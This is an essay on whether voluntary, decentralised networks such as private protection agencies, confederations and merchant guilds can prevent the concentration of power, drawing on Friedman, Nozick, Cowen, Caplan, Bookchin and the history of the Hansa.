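# Can Voluntary, Decentralised Networks Prevent the Concentration of Power?

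## What counts as concentrated power, and what a voluntary network is

Most political theory about the concentration of power relies on a state to prevent it, with a constitution, courts, elections, and a government that can restrain private power but is divided so that it also restrains itself. A less common view is that voluntary, decentralised networks can prevent it. These are networks of people and organisations that join together freely, with no central authority over them, and the claim is that they can stop any one person, company or state from gaining power that nobody else can check. Anarchists and some libertarians have defended versions of this view, as have people who build digital networks more recently. Artificial intelligence (AI) has made the question more pressing because a ruler with enough capable machines may need the cooperation of far fewer people, though the same machines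 might also strengthen the many small parties who want to resist.

Suppose forty towns along one coast each govern themselves, with no government over them all. A company gains control of the only deep-water harbour and announces that any town wishing to ship goods must accept its taxes and its courts. A town that refuses alone loses its trade. If all forty refuse together, they might win, since a harbour without cargo earns nothing, but somebody has to organise the refusal, and a few towns may do better by striking a private deal. Each town would also like to free ride, the economists' term for enjoying a shared good, such as defence, while leaving others to pay for it. Firms that depend on one supplier are in much the same position, as are online communities that run on one company's servers.

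### Two tests for concentrated power

Social scientists have often defined power as getting one's way against other people. The sociologist Max Weber defined it as the probability that someone can carry out his own will "despite resistance". The political scientist Robert Dahl held that A has power over B to the extent that A can get B to do something that B would not otherwise do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Perspectives on Power* (2005) gives both as classic statements of "power over". By these definitions, the test for the harbour company is whether it can impose its will on the towns.

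That test alone is too broad, because a tax office passes it, and so does any elected government with a police force. Unlike with a tyrant, other people can stop them through a court order or an election and put someone else in their place. Power counts as concentrated when one actor, or a few acting together, can impose their will on the rest and the rest can neither stop nor remove them. A ceremonial monarch whom nobody can dismiss does not meet this definition, because the monarch cannot impose anything. A prime minister with a huge majority does not meet it either, as long as voters can remove them at the next election.

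Whether power counts as concentrated depends a good deal on whom one includes in "the rest". Almost six billion people live in countries without free and fair elections, according to *Extreme power concentration* (2025), a profile by Rose Hadshar for the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours. Many of their rulers meet the definition within their own countries, but none meets it for the whole world. Hadshar defines extreme power concentration as a small number of people making all the important decisions about the world's future. Seizing one government, even the most powerful, would not meet her definition, because no single institution makes all those decisions today. The looser definition is more useful for towns, firms and online communities, because a local tyrant can take them over long before anyone rules the planet.

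Wealth and size are poor measures of power in this sense. By the 80,000 Hours figures, no company earns as much as 1 per cent of world output, yet a firm with far less revenue than that can dominate a town that has no other employer, while a much richer firm with several good rivals cannot safely raise its prices. The sociologist Michael Mann divides the sources of power into ideological, economic, military and political. *Extreme power concentration: a map and research directions*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, uses his scheme and notes that people can trade one kind for another, as when a businessman backs a politician, but that the kinds stay surprisingly separate, so that a powerful FBI official may struggle to become rich or famous. Influence is also different from power in this sense, because a preacher with a million radio listeners cannot force anything on those who switch off.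 Great wealth or influence is a reason to watch an actor, because either can be used to gain the means of coercion, but neither is enough to show whether others can refuse.

The ability to say no does not always come from a constitution. The LessWrong essay points to soldiers who could refuse an order and officials who could "slow-walk" one. Rulers have needed such people, and that need has restrained them. Nobody designed this check, which is partly why the essay warns that loyal AI agents could remove it without anyone voting to do so.

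A rival tradition treats power as a capacity. Hannah Arendt defined it as "the human ability not just to act but to act in concert". *Studying Power*, from the sociologist William Domhoff's website Who Rules America?, similarly distinguishes collective power, a group's ability to get things done, from distributive power, the ability of some people to prevail over others. Networks need collective power to resist distributive power, but they can also use it to dominate others. Forty towns that can all withhold their cargo on the same morning also have the means to ruin a forty-first town that declines to join them.

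### Voluntary, decentralised and polycentric

An arrangement is voluntary if its members join by consent and can leave without severe hardship, and no one threatens them with force. It is decentralised if it has several decision-making centres and none of them can command all the others. Advocates of networks tend to use the two words together, but an arrangement can have either property without the other.

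A monopoly can be voluntary. If everyone chose the same messaging service because their friends were on it, one company would set the rules without having forced anyone to join. In The Network State's *On Network States* (2022), the American technology investor Balaji Srinivasan argues that the way Ford governs its staff is ethical, whatever its form, as long as everyone has agreed to it and can leave. He grants that Google is trickier, since most people outside China can hardly avoid it, but sets "inescapable global ubiquity" aside as an edge case. For anyone worried about concentrated power, that case matters most. People's consent when they join is little evidence of how hard it will be to leave once everyone else has joined, and a monopoly that began by consent stops being voluntary when leaving becomes harder than its members can bear.

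A federation can be both decentralised and compulsory. American states write their own laws, and Congress cannot order their legislatures to pass a law, but the Supreme Court ruled in 1869 that no state may secede on its own.

A community can oppress people through custom without any central authority. If every household in a village shuns a family for marrying outside the faith, nobody has ordered the shunning and nobody can call it off. The philosopher Iris Marion Young made a similar but broader point about modern industrial societies. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she held that power in them is "widely dispersed and diffused", yet domination and oppression tightly define how people relate to one another. By the two tests above, the village has no concentration of power, because it has no actor to remove. This is a limit of the definition, because a network could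 keep power fully dispersed and still be a miserable place to live.

Polycentric is the more technical term. Vincent Ostrom and two colleagues introduced it in 1961 to describe the many governments in American metropolitan areas, and Elinor Ostrom's research on shared natural resources later made it widely known. McGinnis (2016), in *Polycentric Governance in Theory and Practice*, defines it as many centres of authority with overlapping jurisdictions that keep adjusting to one another and making new agreements, producing a regular social order. The dissertation *Polycentric Governance* puts more weight on the rules. In its definition, the centres act independently but under common rules or norms that limit free riding and harm to others. Forty islands that never trade or quarrel are therefore decentralised but not polycentric, since their jurisdictions don't overlap and they share no rules.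 A polycentric order need not be voluntary. A resident of an American city may live under a council, a county, a school board and a water district, and can leave the water district only by moving house.

### Three ways to run a network

In a network arrangement, independent members govern by coordinating through agreements, standards and mutual sanctions, with no permanent superior. This definition does not specify who governs from day to day. Scholars of public administration have most often used the answer in Provan and Kenis's *Modes of Network Governance* (2008). The paper distinguishes three forms of governance in groups of three or more legally autonomous organisations, such as health agencies, charities and manufacturers, that pursue a common goal as well as their own.

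In the simplest form of network governance, the members run the network jointly and as rough equals, the way investment banks may when they assemble financing for a project. In another, one member leads, such as a hospital in a community health network or a large manufacturer among its suppliers. In the last, a separate body exists only to govern the network and provides none of its services. Nexia International, a global network of accounting firms, has such a body.

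| | Joint government by members | Lead member | Separate administrative body |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of members it suits | Fewer than six to eight | Moderate | Moderate to many |
| Trust it needs | Dense, across the whole network | Thin, centred on the leader | Moderate |
| Agreement on goals it needs | High | Moderately low | Moderately high |
| Contains a centre already | No | Yes | Yes |

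The table lists the conditions under which Provan and Kenis expect each form to work. Two of the three forms have a centre from the start, so the removal test applies inside the network as well as outside it. A lead member is harder to remove than a separate body. It may pay for the administration or control the members' access to outside money, and members who dismiss it lose that support. A separate body has no business of its own to favour, and its board often consists of members, who can in principle replace the staff. Provan and Kenis nevertheless think a network run by a separate body is the least likely of the three forms to change once it exists.

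Joint government has no centre to remove, but it works badly with many members. Seven members make 21 pairs, each a relationship that somebody has to maintain, and the forty towns make 780. Provan and Kenis argue that past ten or twenty organisations, members either neglect the network's problems or spend much of their time coordinating. Enthusiasm fades, a few members end up doing most of the work, and they gradually gain control. Provan and Kenis predict that networks which survive will tend to move from joint government to one of the centralised forms, and seldom back. If they are right, the towns have a problem, because the only form without a centre suits networks of fewer than eight members.

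*Modes of network governance revisited* (van den Oord, Kenis and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 184 empirical studies that cite the original article. Among the studies that found only one of the three forms, 12 described joint government, 35 a lead member and 50 a separate body. These proportions fit the prediction but are weak evidence for it, because about 40 per cent of the studies concern health and social work, most come from Europe and North America, and researchers can more easily find a network that has an office and a director. The reviewers, Kenis among them, concede that all eight propositions in the original article still need to be verified. The few histories they found show change in both directions. The European network of national human rights institutions went from informal cooperation to a lead member and then to a separate body, whereas a set of organisations planning for sea-level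 rise began with a centralised core and became more decentralised. Drift towards a centre looks common, but nobody has shown that it is inevitable. Only 47 of the 184 studies explicitly examined how effective the networks were, and a network that places patients well may be no good at resisting a hostile company.

### Coercion from outside, capture from inside

A network can lose its independence through external coercion or through control of a chokepoint. External coercion is force, or the threat of it, applied to the network or its members by an outside actor, as when the harbour company seizes ships that have not paid. A chokepoint is a place that many members depend on and a single actor can block. The harbour is one, and closing it may work as well as seizing ships. McGinnis notes that the outsiders who impose rules on a group can be corporations or professional associations as well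 as governments. In his account, governance becomes "mere domination" when those in power limit other people's choices with rules they exempt themselves from.

Capture occurs when a minority of the network's members controls its decisions. Suppose the towns form a league to resist the company, and the three richest pay for its ships. Before long those three choose where the ships go, even though nobody has threatened anyone and every vote in the league's council may have been honest.

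The distinction matters because the remedies conflict. Resisting an outsider requires speed, shared funds and somebody who can negotiate for everyone. Provan and Kenis make the point about a much milder kind of pressure, the demands of a funding agency. Responding to them requires centralised action, which is extremely difficult under joint government. Yet a minority can capture each of these assets. An outsider can exploit this too, by bribing or frightening the one town that speaks for the league, whereas in a network without a spokesman it would have to win over the members one at a time. A defence against coercion that ignores capture may therefore only change who holds power.

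### The network state

A "network state" is different from a network arrangement, although the two are easy to confuse. Srinivasan, who proposed the idea in 2022, defines it in The Network State as a closely aligned online community, able to act together, that crowdfunds land around the world and eventually obtains diplomatic recognition from existing states. The community starts online and later uses the internet to link its scattered properties. Próspera, a privately governed zone on a Honduran island, is the best-known project of a similar kind.

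Such a community is centralised internally. Srinivasan wants a recognised founder, because somebody must make contentious decisions, and a governing group with "root access", meaning the total control that a system administrator has over a company's computers. After a digital trial, that group could freeze an offender's deposit and lock the offender out of the community's doors. Members' freedom to leave is supposed to keep the group honest. They hold their own cryptographic keys and can leave at any time to join or found another community. By the two tests, then, the founder can impose a good deal, and the members' main recourse is to leave. How good a recourse that is depends on what they must leave behind, including any frozen deposit.

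The network arrangement, if there is one, lies in the relations among many such communities. Srinivasan imagines people switching between them as they now switch between ride-hailing apps, but he does not rely on voluntary order alone. He writes that without recognition, any government can invade a community at will while other governments shrug, and he describes recognition as a non-binding commitment not to invade. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, asked in *What do I think about network states?* (2022), among other things, whether it made sense to tie the idea to blockchains at all.

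### Three positions

Srinivasan's proposal belongs to a much older debate. Some anarchists and libertarians hold that voluntary order is enough to prevent the concentration of power, because agreements can be self-enforcing (each party gains by keeping them as long as the others do) and because people who feel threatened will combine against anyone who tries to dominate them. Their critics reply that a network strong enough to defend itself is also strong enough to bully others, so its leading members will eventually form a cartel, which will become a state once it commands force. Those who favour polycentric government think many independent authorities can keep power dispersed, provided they share rules that somebody can enforce.

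## The case for order without a central authority

Two groups argue that people can keep order voluntarily, without a central authority, though they disagree about most other things. Libertarian economists want private firms to take over the work of police and courts. Left-wing anarchists want a federation of self-governing towns, and some would abolish the market along with the state. Both groups think a central authority with a monopoly of force is the main danger.

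### Protection for sale

The best-known statement of the market version is *The Machinery of Freedom*, which the American economist David Friedman (1995) first published in 1973. He defines a government as an agency of legitimised coercion, meaning that most people accept acts by it that they would call crimes if anyone else committed them, such as taking money without consent. He argues that private firms could do the useful part of a government's work without being allowed to coerce people in this way. They would sell protection as firms already sell locks and burglar alarms, and some might insure their clients against theft.

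The obvious worry is that rival firms will fight. Friedman answers it with a story in which he comes home to find his television missing and calls his agency, Tannahelp, whose camera has recorded a man named Joe Bock carrying it out. A Tannahelp agent asks Joe to return the set and pay ten dollars for the trouble. Joe refuses, so the agent tells him that six large employees will come for it in the morning. Joe replies that he has an agency too, Dawn Defense, and that it must protect him if they break in.

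The agent then telephones Dawn Defense. If one firm sends six men and the other sends eight, somebody may get hurt. Whoever wins, both firms may have to pay their staff more for the risk and raise their prices, and a competitor will take their customers. The firms therefore agree to take the case to a reputable arbitrator. If the arbitrator finds Joe innocent, Tannahelp pays him and Dawn Defense for their time and trouble. If the arbitrator finds him guilty, Dawn Defense stands aside while Tannahelp collects the television.

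Friedman calls this a makeshift. Established agencies would agree in advance on an arbitrator, and so on the law that would apply between their clients. The timing matters because a thief caught on camera has nothing to gain from a fair hearing, but before any theft almost everyone, including criminals, wants laws that protect them. Agencies would also bargain over the content of the law. Suppose one agency's clients value a court that uses the death penalty at $20,000 a year, and another's value a court without it at $40,000. The second agency can pay the first $30,000 a year to accept its court, leaving both sets of clients better off. An agency that wanted a court tolerant of theft would likewise have to compensate the victims, but it could not afford to because stolen goods are usually worth less to the thief than to the owner.

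In a later essay, *Anarchy and Efficient Law* (1996), Friedman concedes that this bargaining starts from force. Agencies that can't agree on an arbitrator must either fight or improvise deals to avoid fighting, which suggests that an agency with less to fear from a fight can hold out for better terms. He expects strength to matter mainly at the beginning, because everyone loses something by reopening a settlement. He points out that national borders do not move half a mile each time one country grows a little richer. The comparison is fair for small changes in strength, but large changes have moved many borders.

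The Harvard economist Dani Rodrik has objected that self-enforcing agreements "do not scale up". Bruce Benson, an economist in the market camp, replied in *Polycentric Governance*, a short essay that shares its title with the dissertation mentioned earlier. He thinks small groups can stay small and still deal with one another. In his account, if a trader in one group defaults on a debt to a member of another, the trader's own group pays the creditor. The trader then owes the money to neighbours who can shut him out. A joint panel or a trusted outsider settles disputes between groups but has no authority over what happens inside either one.

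Businesses already settle many disputes privately. *Privatizing the Adjudication of Disputes* (Caplan and Stringham, 2010) cites a survey in which 79 per cent of 1,000 of the largest American corporations had used arbitration in the previous three years. It also describes a committee that Visa set up to judge disputes between its member banks quickly, under its own rules and without lawyers. These examples show that private judges can attract willing customers, but they are weaker evidence for a society without a state, because government courts will usually enforce an arbitrator's decision if the loser refuses to pay. Friedman answers that this enforcement is recent, and that merchants once complied because a trader who ignored a ruling found it hard to get anyone else to sign a contract with him.

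### Assemblies and delegates

The communal version is older. In *The Principle of Federation* (1863), the French anarchist Pierre-Joseph Proudhon defined a federation as a contract in which towns or provinces take on equal obligations for specific purposes and keep more power than they give up. He wanted the centre's powers to shrink as new members joined, the reverse of what he saw in centralised states. He also warned that letting one member govern the others would put the federation "on the road to despotism".

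Proudhon was thinking of the coup of December 1851, when Louis-Napoleon, the elected president of France, seized full power and the provinces failed to stop him. Proudhon thought the coup would have failed if the provinces had governed themselves, because the president's troops would have controlled little beyond the Paris garrison and the ministries. By the same reasoning, he thought a revolutionary rising in Paris would achieve nothing if Lyon, Marseilles and the other cities did not follow.

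Some socialists replied that the people should take over the central state and use it for better ends. In *The State* (1896), the Russian anarchist Peter Kropotkin answered that the state would change them before they could do so. The founders of the French Third Republic, he wrote, had sincerely hoped to use the old administration for republican purposes. They changed the official stamp on the documents but kept the ministries, the centralisation and the favours to privileged groups, and officials still exchanged fifty documents whenever the wind blew a tree across a road. He concluded that a revolution had to replace the state's administration with a federation built up from the village commune. He took the Swiss union of towns and villages as living proof that people could form such a federation freely.

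The American writer Murray Bookchin (1989), in *The Meaning of Confederalism*, was more specific about the institutions. Residents of a village, town or city neighbourhood meet face to face in an assembly to make policy. They send delegates to a council that coordinates and administers the assemblies' decisions. Each assembly gives its delegates binding instructions and can recall them at any time. Bookchin thought it essential to separate making policy from carrying it out, because delegates who begin to make policy "quickly become bureaucrats".

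In the coastal example, each of the forty towns would vote on whether to boycott the harbour company, and its delegate would carry that decision to a joint council. The company could still bribe a delegate, but it would gain very little, since the delegate has no authority to change the town's position. This process is slow. If the company made a new offer every week, forty assemblies would have to meet every week to answer it.

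Bookchin did not think small scale was enough. Feudal Europe was highly decentralised and rigidly hierarchical, he pointed out, and self-sufficient villages in India and China had supported despotic empires. He wanted communities to depend on one another, and he relied heavily on educating citizens in self-government. When a critic asked what would stop Troy, New York, from dumping sewage into the river that supplied towns downstream, Bookchin replied that people in the kind of society he had in mind would not choose to do it. That may be true of most towns, but it leaves the towns downstream without a remedy against one that does dump its sewage. Proudhon, who was blunter, thought members had a right to secede over matters the federal contract did not cover, but that if a minority's claims endangered the liberty of the rest, war would settle the question in favour of the larger side.

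### Punishment without police

Both versions need a way to make people keep their word, and they rely on mostly the same tools. A person with a reputation for cheating finds fewer partners. Milgrom, North and Weingast's study of medieval merchant courts showed that this can work in large groups. Even if any two traders rarely meet, the risk of losing standing with the whole group can keep a trader honest with each member, provided that news of cheating reaches the trader's next partners.

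A trader with a bad reputation loses business when others refuse to deal with him, and ostracism cuts him off socially as well. Under Flemish regulations of 1240, a merchant who defied the guild could not sell, lodge or eat with the other merchants, or store his wool in their ships. Anyone who broke the ostracism paid a fine of five shillings. Without such a penalty, each member has a reason to leave the shunning to others.

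Exit works in the opposite direction, protecting members against the people who govern them. EconLog (2009) quotes the libertarian economist Murray Rothbard, who thought private judges would stay honest because customers could always go "down the road to another judge or court". Friedman imagines a world where everyone lives in a caravan and can change countries at no cost. In his example, the president of France announces conscription, and by the next morning everyone has left except three generals and twenty-seven war correspondents. In Bookchin's federation, members can also recall a delegate without leaving.

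These tools can undermine one another. Exit protects people only if they can easily go elsewhere, and in that case ostracism does not hurt them. Bookchin wanted towns to rely on one another so that they would not turn inward. That reliance would make a boycott by the other towns hurt, but it would also make it harder for a town to leave if the others were mistreating it.

### The merchant guilds

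One well-studied case of private enforcement concerns merchants who traded in foreign cities in the late Middle Ages. A ruler strong enough to protect them could also rob them. *Coordination, Commitment, and Enforcement* (Greif, Milgrom and Weingast, 1994) argues that merchant guilds solved this problem by making the threat of a collective boycott credible, and that rulers encouraged the guilds because merchants would not come without some assurance of safety.

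Their model explains why a robbed merchant cannot do the job alone. Suppose trade in a city has grown to its most valuable level, so that one merchant more or less makes almost no difference to the total. A ruler who stops protecting a few merchants saves money today, and when they stay away he loses almost no tax. This holds however much he cares about the future, and it still holds if each victim persuades a few friends to stay away too. If every merchant leaves, however, he loses all his revenue from trade. Honesty then pays when

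c ≤ (τ − c) × δ/(1 − δ)

where c is the cost of protecting each unit of trade, τ is the tax on it, and δ is the weight the ruler gives to next season's income compared with this season's. With a tax of 10 per cent and protection costing 4 per cent, the ruler keeps his word as long as δ is at least 0.4, which means that a fairly impatient ruler would still behave.

Boycotts are hard to sustain because, as goods become scarce, the city can offer excellent terms to any merchant who breaks ranks, and it has good reason to honour them. Greif and his co-authors concluded that a guild often needed power over its own members as well as a way to spread news. Greif's later book chapter, *Securing Property Rights from the Grabbing Hand of the State*, traces this problem through the history of the Hansa, a league of German trading towns. In 1280 German merchants and most other foreigners moved their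 trade from Bruges to Aardenburg because of mistreatment. Bruges made a new agreement after two years, then kept its promises to the well-organised Italians and Spaniards but not to the Germans. The Germans' local office had authority only over merchants who were in Bruges, so others could come to trade in their place.

Four years later the German towns stopped food exports to Norway after Norwegians plundered a German ship. They posted ships in the Danish straits to catch smugglers. The embargo caused a famine that forced Norway to make amends. Bremen refused to take part, so the other towns shut its merchants out of every German trading office abroad. When the Germans boycotted Bruges again, from 1307 to 1309, they did it without the other foreigners and won. In 1358 the Hansa threatened any town that broke ranks with permanent exclusion. Cologne turned down Bruges's offer of special privileges,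 and Bruges came to terms in 1360.

Economists still dispute how much discipline the guilds needed. In *Coordination, Compensation and the Expansion of Trade*, von der Fehr and Harbord (2011) showed that under other plausible assumptions about the cost of protection, individual boycotts would deter a ruler as effectively as a collective one. They also argued that a boycott could enforce itself if guilds limited their membership and ended the boycott once the city paid compensation. They attribute a more hostile reading to Dessi and Ogilvie, in which guilds colluded with rulers to restrict trade and share the profits. The history of Bruges fits the original account well, since the Germans began to win once they could punish their own side, but it covers only a few episodes involving one league.

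This history gives advocates of voluntary order considerable support. Merchants who had no army in Flanders made a stronger party keep its promises without help from a higher authority. But their own organisations did not fully meet the test for a voluntary arrangement. Many guilds were almost the same body as the town government, the Hansa stopped ships by force, and the penalty for breaking its embargo on the Russian city of Novgorod was death. Still, members often obeyed mainly because they would lose valuable trading privileges at home if the guild expelled them.

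### Why power would stay dispersed

The argument about power begins with the claim that a network has no central office for anyone to seize. Someone who took over Tannahelp or a town council would control only that one company or town. This safeguard depends on members having roughly similar strength, because the head office of an agency that protected half the country would be close to a seat of government. Friedman thought two or three agencies covering the United States might well conspire to rule it, but that 10,000 could not, and he guessed that the number would be nearer 10,000. For a population of 200 million, that means about 20,000 clients each. His evidence was that big-city police forces seemed far too large to be efficient, which is thin support for a claim so important to the argument. The economist Tyler Cowen has questioned whether even a large number of agencies would help,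 since agencies that must cooperate to settle disputes could also cooperate to dominate.

The next premise is that an abusive organisation loses its members. An agency that fights its disputes in clients' front gardens loses those clients, and then it has no money to pay its fighters. This works only if members can leave easily. Friedman's scheme makes that easier than Bookchin's, because people could change protectors without moving house, whereas someone who wants to leave one of Bookchin's towns has to sell up and find another. But an abuser can make leaving harder. An agency that is already willing to use force can threaten anyone who cancels a contract, and the client then needs another agency strong enough to counter the threat. The premise also assumes that the abuser depends on its members' payments, so losing members would not restrain one with money from elsewhere.

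The remaining premise is that a would-be ruler must defeat many units one at a time, as Proudhon thought Louis-Napoleon would have had to. Whether this is an obstacle depends on how strong the units are and whether they help one another. If forty equal towns each stand alone, the aggressor's first war is an even fight. If it wins with few losses and can use what it captures, it is about twice as strong as its next opponent, and fighting the towns one at a time becomes an advantage. Fighting them one at a time is an obstacle when conquered towns are hard to control or when the others defend whichever town is attacked.

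Friedman's conclusion was cautious. He thought private protection would be "reasonably stable against internal threats" once it was widely accepted over a large area. He also thought it would be safer than a state, because firms would choose managers who could please customers rather than people who liked giving orders. He saw the final safeguard as an armed population willing to use its weapons. An Econlib writer who admires the book notes that he admitted anarchists, himself included, had no good answer yet to foreign armies. Benson similarly grants that many stateless groups could not resist takeover by others organised for violence. Medieval Iceland, a favourite example of law without a state, eventually submitted to the king of Norway.

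## The case that cooperating networks turn into cartels or states

Friedman and Benson worried about foreign armies, but other writers, several of them sympathetic to private protection, think the greater danger is the agencies' success at cooperating. If rival agencies can agree on how to keep the peace, they may also be able to agree on who may sell protection and what everyone must pay for it.

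### How one agency could become a state

The American philosopher Robert Nozick argued that competing agencies much like Friedman's could turn into a state. Rothbard had told him in the late 1960s that even a state that did nothing but protect people would have to violate their rights to exist. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Nozick tried to show that such a state, which he called a minimal state, could arise without anyone planning it or wronging anyone.

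Suppose two agencies disagree about whether a client is guilty, and they fight. If one of them usually wins, the loser's clients will move to the winner. If each wins near its own headquarters, people will sign up with whichever is stronger where they live, dividing the territory between them. If the two are evenly matched, they will accept a common judge to avoid constant fighting and form one federation. In each case, almost everyone in a given area ends up under a single system for settling disputes. Essential Scholars (2023), a series of introductions to major thinkers, quotes Nozick's conclusion that the process produces "something very much resembling a minimal state".

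An agency can also come to dominate without fighting. The philosopher Eric Mack, writing for the book's fiftieth anniversary, explains that people settle disputes more cheaply and peacefully when both sides belong to the same agency, so large agencies attract clients and grow larger still. If disputes arose at random, a client of an agency covering 60 per cent of the population could expect to settle 60 per cent of her disputes in-house, compared with 5 per cent for a client of an agency covering 5 per cent.

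This dominant agency would not yet be a state, because some people would still belong to its rivals and a state needs a near-monopoly on force. Nozick uses an argument about risk to explain how it would become one. In Mack's illustration, a neighbour's dead tree has a 10 per cent chance of falling on a house if a storm comes. The homeowner may insist that the neighbour take it down, but should bear some or all of the cost. Nozick thinks the dominant agency may likewise ban a rival's unreliable methods of deciding guilt if it compensates the people who relied on them. The natural compensation is protection, so the agency ends up protecting people who never signed up.

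A rival with perfectly reliable methods is a harder case. Nozick gives the dominant agency a right to inspect those methods and to forbid them until it is satisfied that they are reliable. He accepts that the rival has the same right to inspect the dominant agency, but only the dominant agency is strong enough to use it.

In *Robert Nozick and the Immaculate Conception of the State*, Rothbard argued that shutting down an honest competitor violates its rights. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Robert Nozick's Political Philosophy*, Nozick never discusses how much the dominant agency would owe a reliable agency that it shut down. These objections concern whether the state would be legitimate, but anyone worried about concentrated power has reason to worry even if every step towards that state was legitimate. Mack points out that Nozick's minimal state is a business,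 with stockholders and a board but no constitution or separation of powers. Its clients could in principle leave for a competitor, but the agency would judge whether the competitor's methods were acceptable.

One of the argument's two weak points as a prediction is its assumption that some agency will keep winning its fights. *Public choice and the economic analysis of anarchy* (Powell and Stringham, 2009) describes a model by the economist Jack Hirshleifer in which anarchy can be stable only if returns to fighting diminish strongly, meaning that each extra unit of fighting effort gains much less than the last. Grossman, Kim and Mendoza later changed the model to separate the resources people fought over from the time and effort they used to fight. In their version, anarchy could survive without Hirshleifer's condition.

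The other weak point is the assumption that clients need a large agency. A customer of a small telephone company can call everyone in the country as long as the large companies connect her calls. In the same way, a client of a tiny agency would get peaceful settlements if that agency had arbitration agreements with all the others. Nozick's dominant agency would then have little advantage, unless the large agencies refused to make such agreements.

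### Why a network might collude

In *Law as a Public Good* (1992), Tyler Cowen gave a reason to expect refusals, which he restated in his *Rejoinder to David Friedman on the Economics of Anarchy* (1994). Cowen argued that an agency's clients mind if other agencies ignore its decisions, whereas a supermarket's customers don't mind if it is in a price war with a rival. An agency therefore needs friendly relations with its competitors to be worth hiring, which is why Cowen called protection a "network industry".

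Agencies with different laws would also need the advance agreements that Friedman described, so that each dispute between their clients ended in one decision, and they can't compete on this part of the service.

The network must also be able to punish outlaws, meaning agencies that defy its rulings. Cowen thought market forces alone might favour some of them. An agency could advertise that it would never hand over a guilty client for trial, and plenty of people might pay for that. The other agencies could stop it by threatening force or by cutting off all relations with it.

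They could treat an agency that broke a price agreement in the same way. Ordinary cartels tend to collapse because members secretly undercut one another and newcomers enter the market. In Cowen's network, the other members would refuse to deal with a price-cutter or newcomer, which could not attract clients without their cooperation. The members could then divide the country into exclusive territories and begin to tax. Cowen therefore argued that a network strong enough to keep order is also strong enough to collude.

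Cowen and the economist Daniel Sutter extended the argument beyond protection agencies in *The Costs of Cooperation* (1999). They held that the conditions that help people provide shared goods also help them run business cartels and practise racial discrimination. For example, neighbours who reliably shun cheats can also shun a landlord who rents to a family of another race.

Friedman replied to Cowen in *Law as a Private Good* (1994). He argued that the network would not need to punish outlaw agencies, because the cost of fighting would ruin them without an organised boycott. An agency known for shielding the guilty would also attract mostly criminals, who start the most disputes and are expensive to protect.

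Cowen replied that Friedman considered only agencies that fought over everything. An outlaw agency, he argued, could settle its clients' ordinary disputes peacefully and refuse only to hand anyone over for punishment. This reply is partly convincing, because a rich smuggling business might pay such an agency enough to cover the trouble it would cause, though burglars hardly could.

Friedman also thought that a large number of agencies would make collusion difficult. Cowen replied that the number of agencies matters much less than the number of bodies that make final rulings. If 10,000 agencies sent their disputes to the same three courts, there would be three centres of power. And if each cartel covered only a small area, the result would resemble the Swiss confederacy more than a united Europe, with many small governments that would probably merge over time. This possibility gives Cowen's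 critics some support, because a thousand small governments would concentrate power far less than one large government, though they would still be a poor result for an anarchist and perhaps for people living under the worst of them.

Friedman and Cowen also disagreed about character. Friedman expected managers to be less fond of power than politicians, and thought that "restraints interior to the men with guns" prevent military coups. Cowen saw little difference in temperament between businessmen and politicians, and suspected that a privately owned network would be a more tempting tool for a coup because its owners could keep the profits.

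### Shared standards and fixed prices

Bryan Caplan, then at Princeton, gave a more precise reply in *Outline of a Critique of Tyler Cowen's "Law as a Public Good"* (1993). He separated boycotts that serve the boycotter from boycotts that require a sacrifice. Nobody has to force a shopkeeper to avoid a known thief, but refusing to deal with an honest firm because it charges too little is a sacrifice for the benefit of the industry, and most firms will make it only under pressure. Caplan and Stringham's *Networks, Law, and the Paradox of Cooperation* (2003) based its reply to Cowen on the difference between cooperation that is self-enforcing and cooperation that is not.

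Two simple games show the difference. In the first table, two agencies called Able and Baker choose which court will hear disputes between their clients. In the second, they have agreed to charge a high price, and each decides whether to keep the agreement. The numbers are invented, and each cell gives Able's gain followed by Baker's.

**Illustration: sharing a court**

| | Baker uses court A | Baker uses court B |
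|---|---|---|
| **Able uses court A** | 3, 3 | 0, 0 |
| **Able uses court B** | 0, 0 | 3, 3 |

**Illustration: fixing a price**

| | Baker keeps the price high | Baker cuts its price |
|---|---|---|
| **Able keeps the price high** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **Able cuts its price** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

Once both agencies use court A, neither gains by switching, so nobody has to enforce the arrangement. Under the price agreement, each agency earns more by cutting its price, whatever the other does. Both therefore cut, and each ends up with 2 instead of 3.

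Price agreements can last if the parties deal with each other repeatedly. Imagine that one cut ends the agreement for good. Able then compares 3 in every period with 4 once and 2 ever after. It does better to keep the price high if δ, the weight it gives to the next period's income, is at least 0.5. Caplan covers the case of many firms in his lecture notes, *Repeated Games, Competition, and Cooperation, II*. If N firms share a monopoly profit equally, and a cheat can take all of it once before prices collapse, the agreement holds only when

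δ ≥ 1 − 1/N

The threshold for δ is 0.5 for two firms, 0.95 for twenty, and 0.9999 for Friedman's 10,000. This partly supports his view that the number of firms matters, but the speed of detection matters too. A firm that values income a year away at 95 per cent of income today, and can detect a price cut within a week, has a weekly δ of about 0.999, which is enough to sustain a cartel of about a thousand firms.

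The second table changes if Able and Baker belong to a larger network that can expel price-cutters. If expulsion costs an agency more than 1, each does better to keep its price high whatever the other does, and price-fixing becomes as self-enforcing as sharing a court. Caplan accepted this, writing that all networks can easily organise boycotts that benefit the boycotters, but that only a fairly strong network can enforce boycotts that cost its members something.

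Caplan therefore tried to show that protection agencies would form weak networks, which members could leave without losing much. A bank can't issue a widely accepted credit card without a network that has signed up millions of shops and owns the computers that process payments. An economist with a secure job, by contrast, could leave the American Economic Association and lose little more than some convenient meetings. Caplan thought protection agencies were closer to the economist, because they could still patrol streets, guard buildings and walk people home after being expelled from a network. Even if a cartel controlled arbitration, plenty of other firms would still have weapons. He imagined perhaps ten to thirty weak networks, connected by contracts between pairs of them.

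Caplan relied a good deal on the observation that most crime is local. Los Angeles might have twenty agencies, but they would rarely have a case with an agency in Boston, so he saw no need for a national network. This is a good argument against a national cartel but a poor one against a local cartel, because Caplan also held that networks are strongest when all the firms constantly deal with one another, as the twenty agencies in Los Angeles would.

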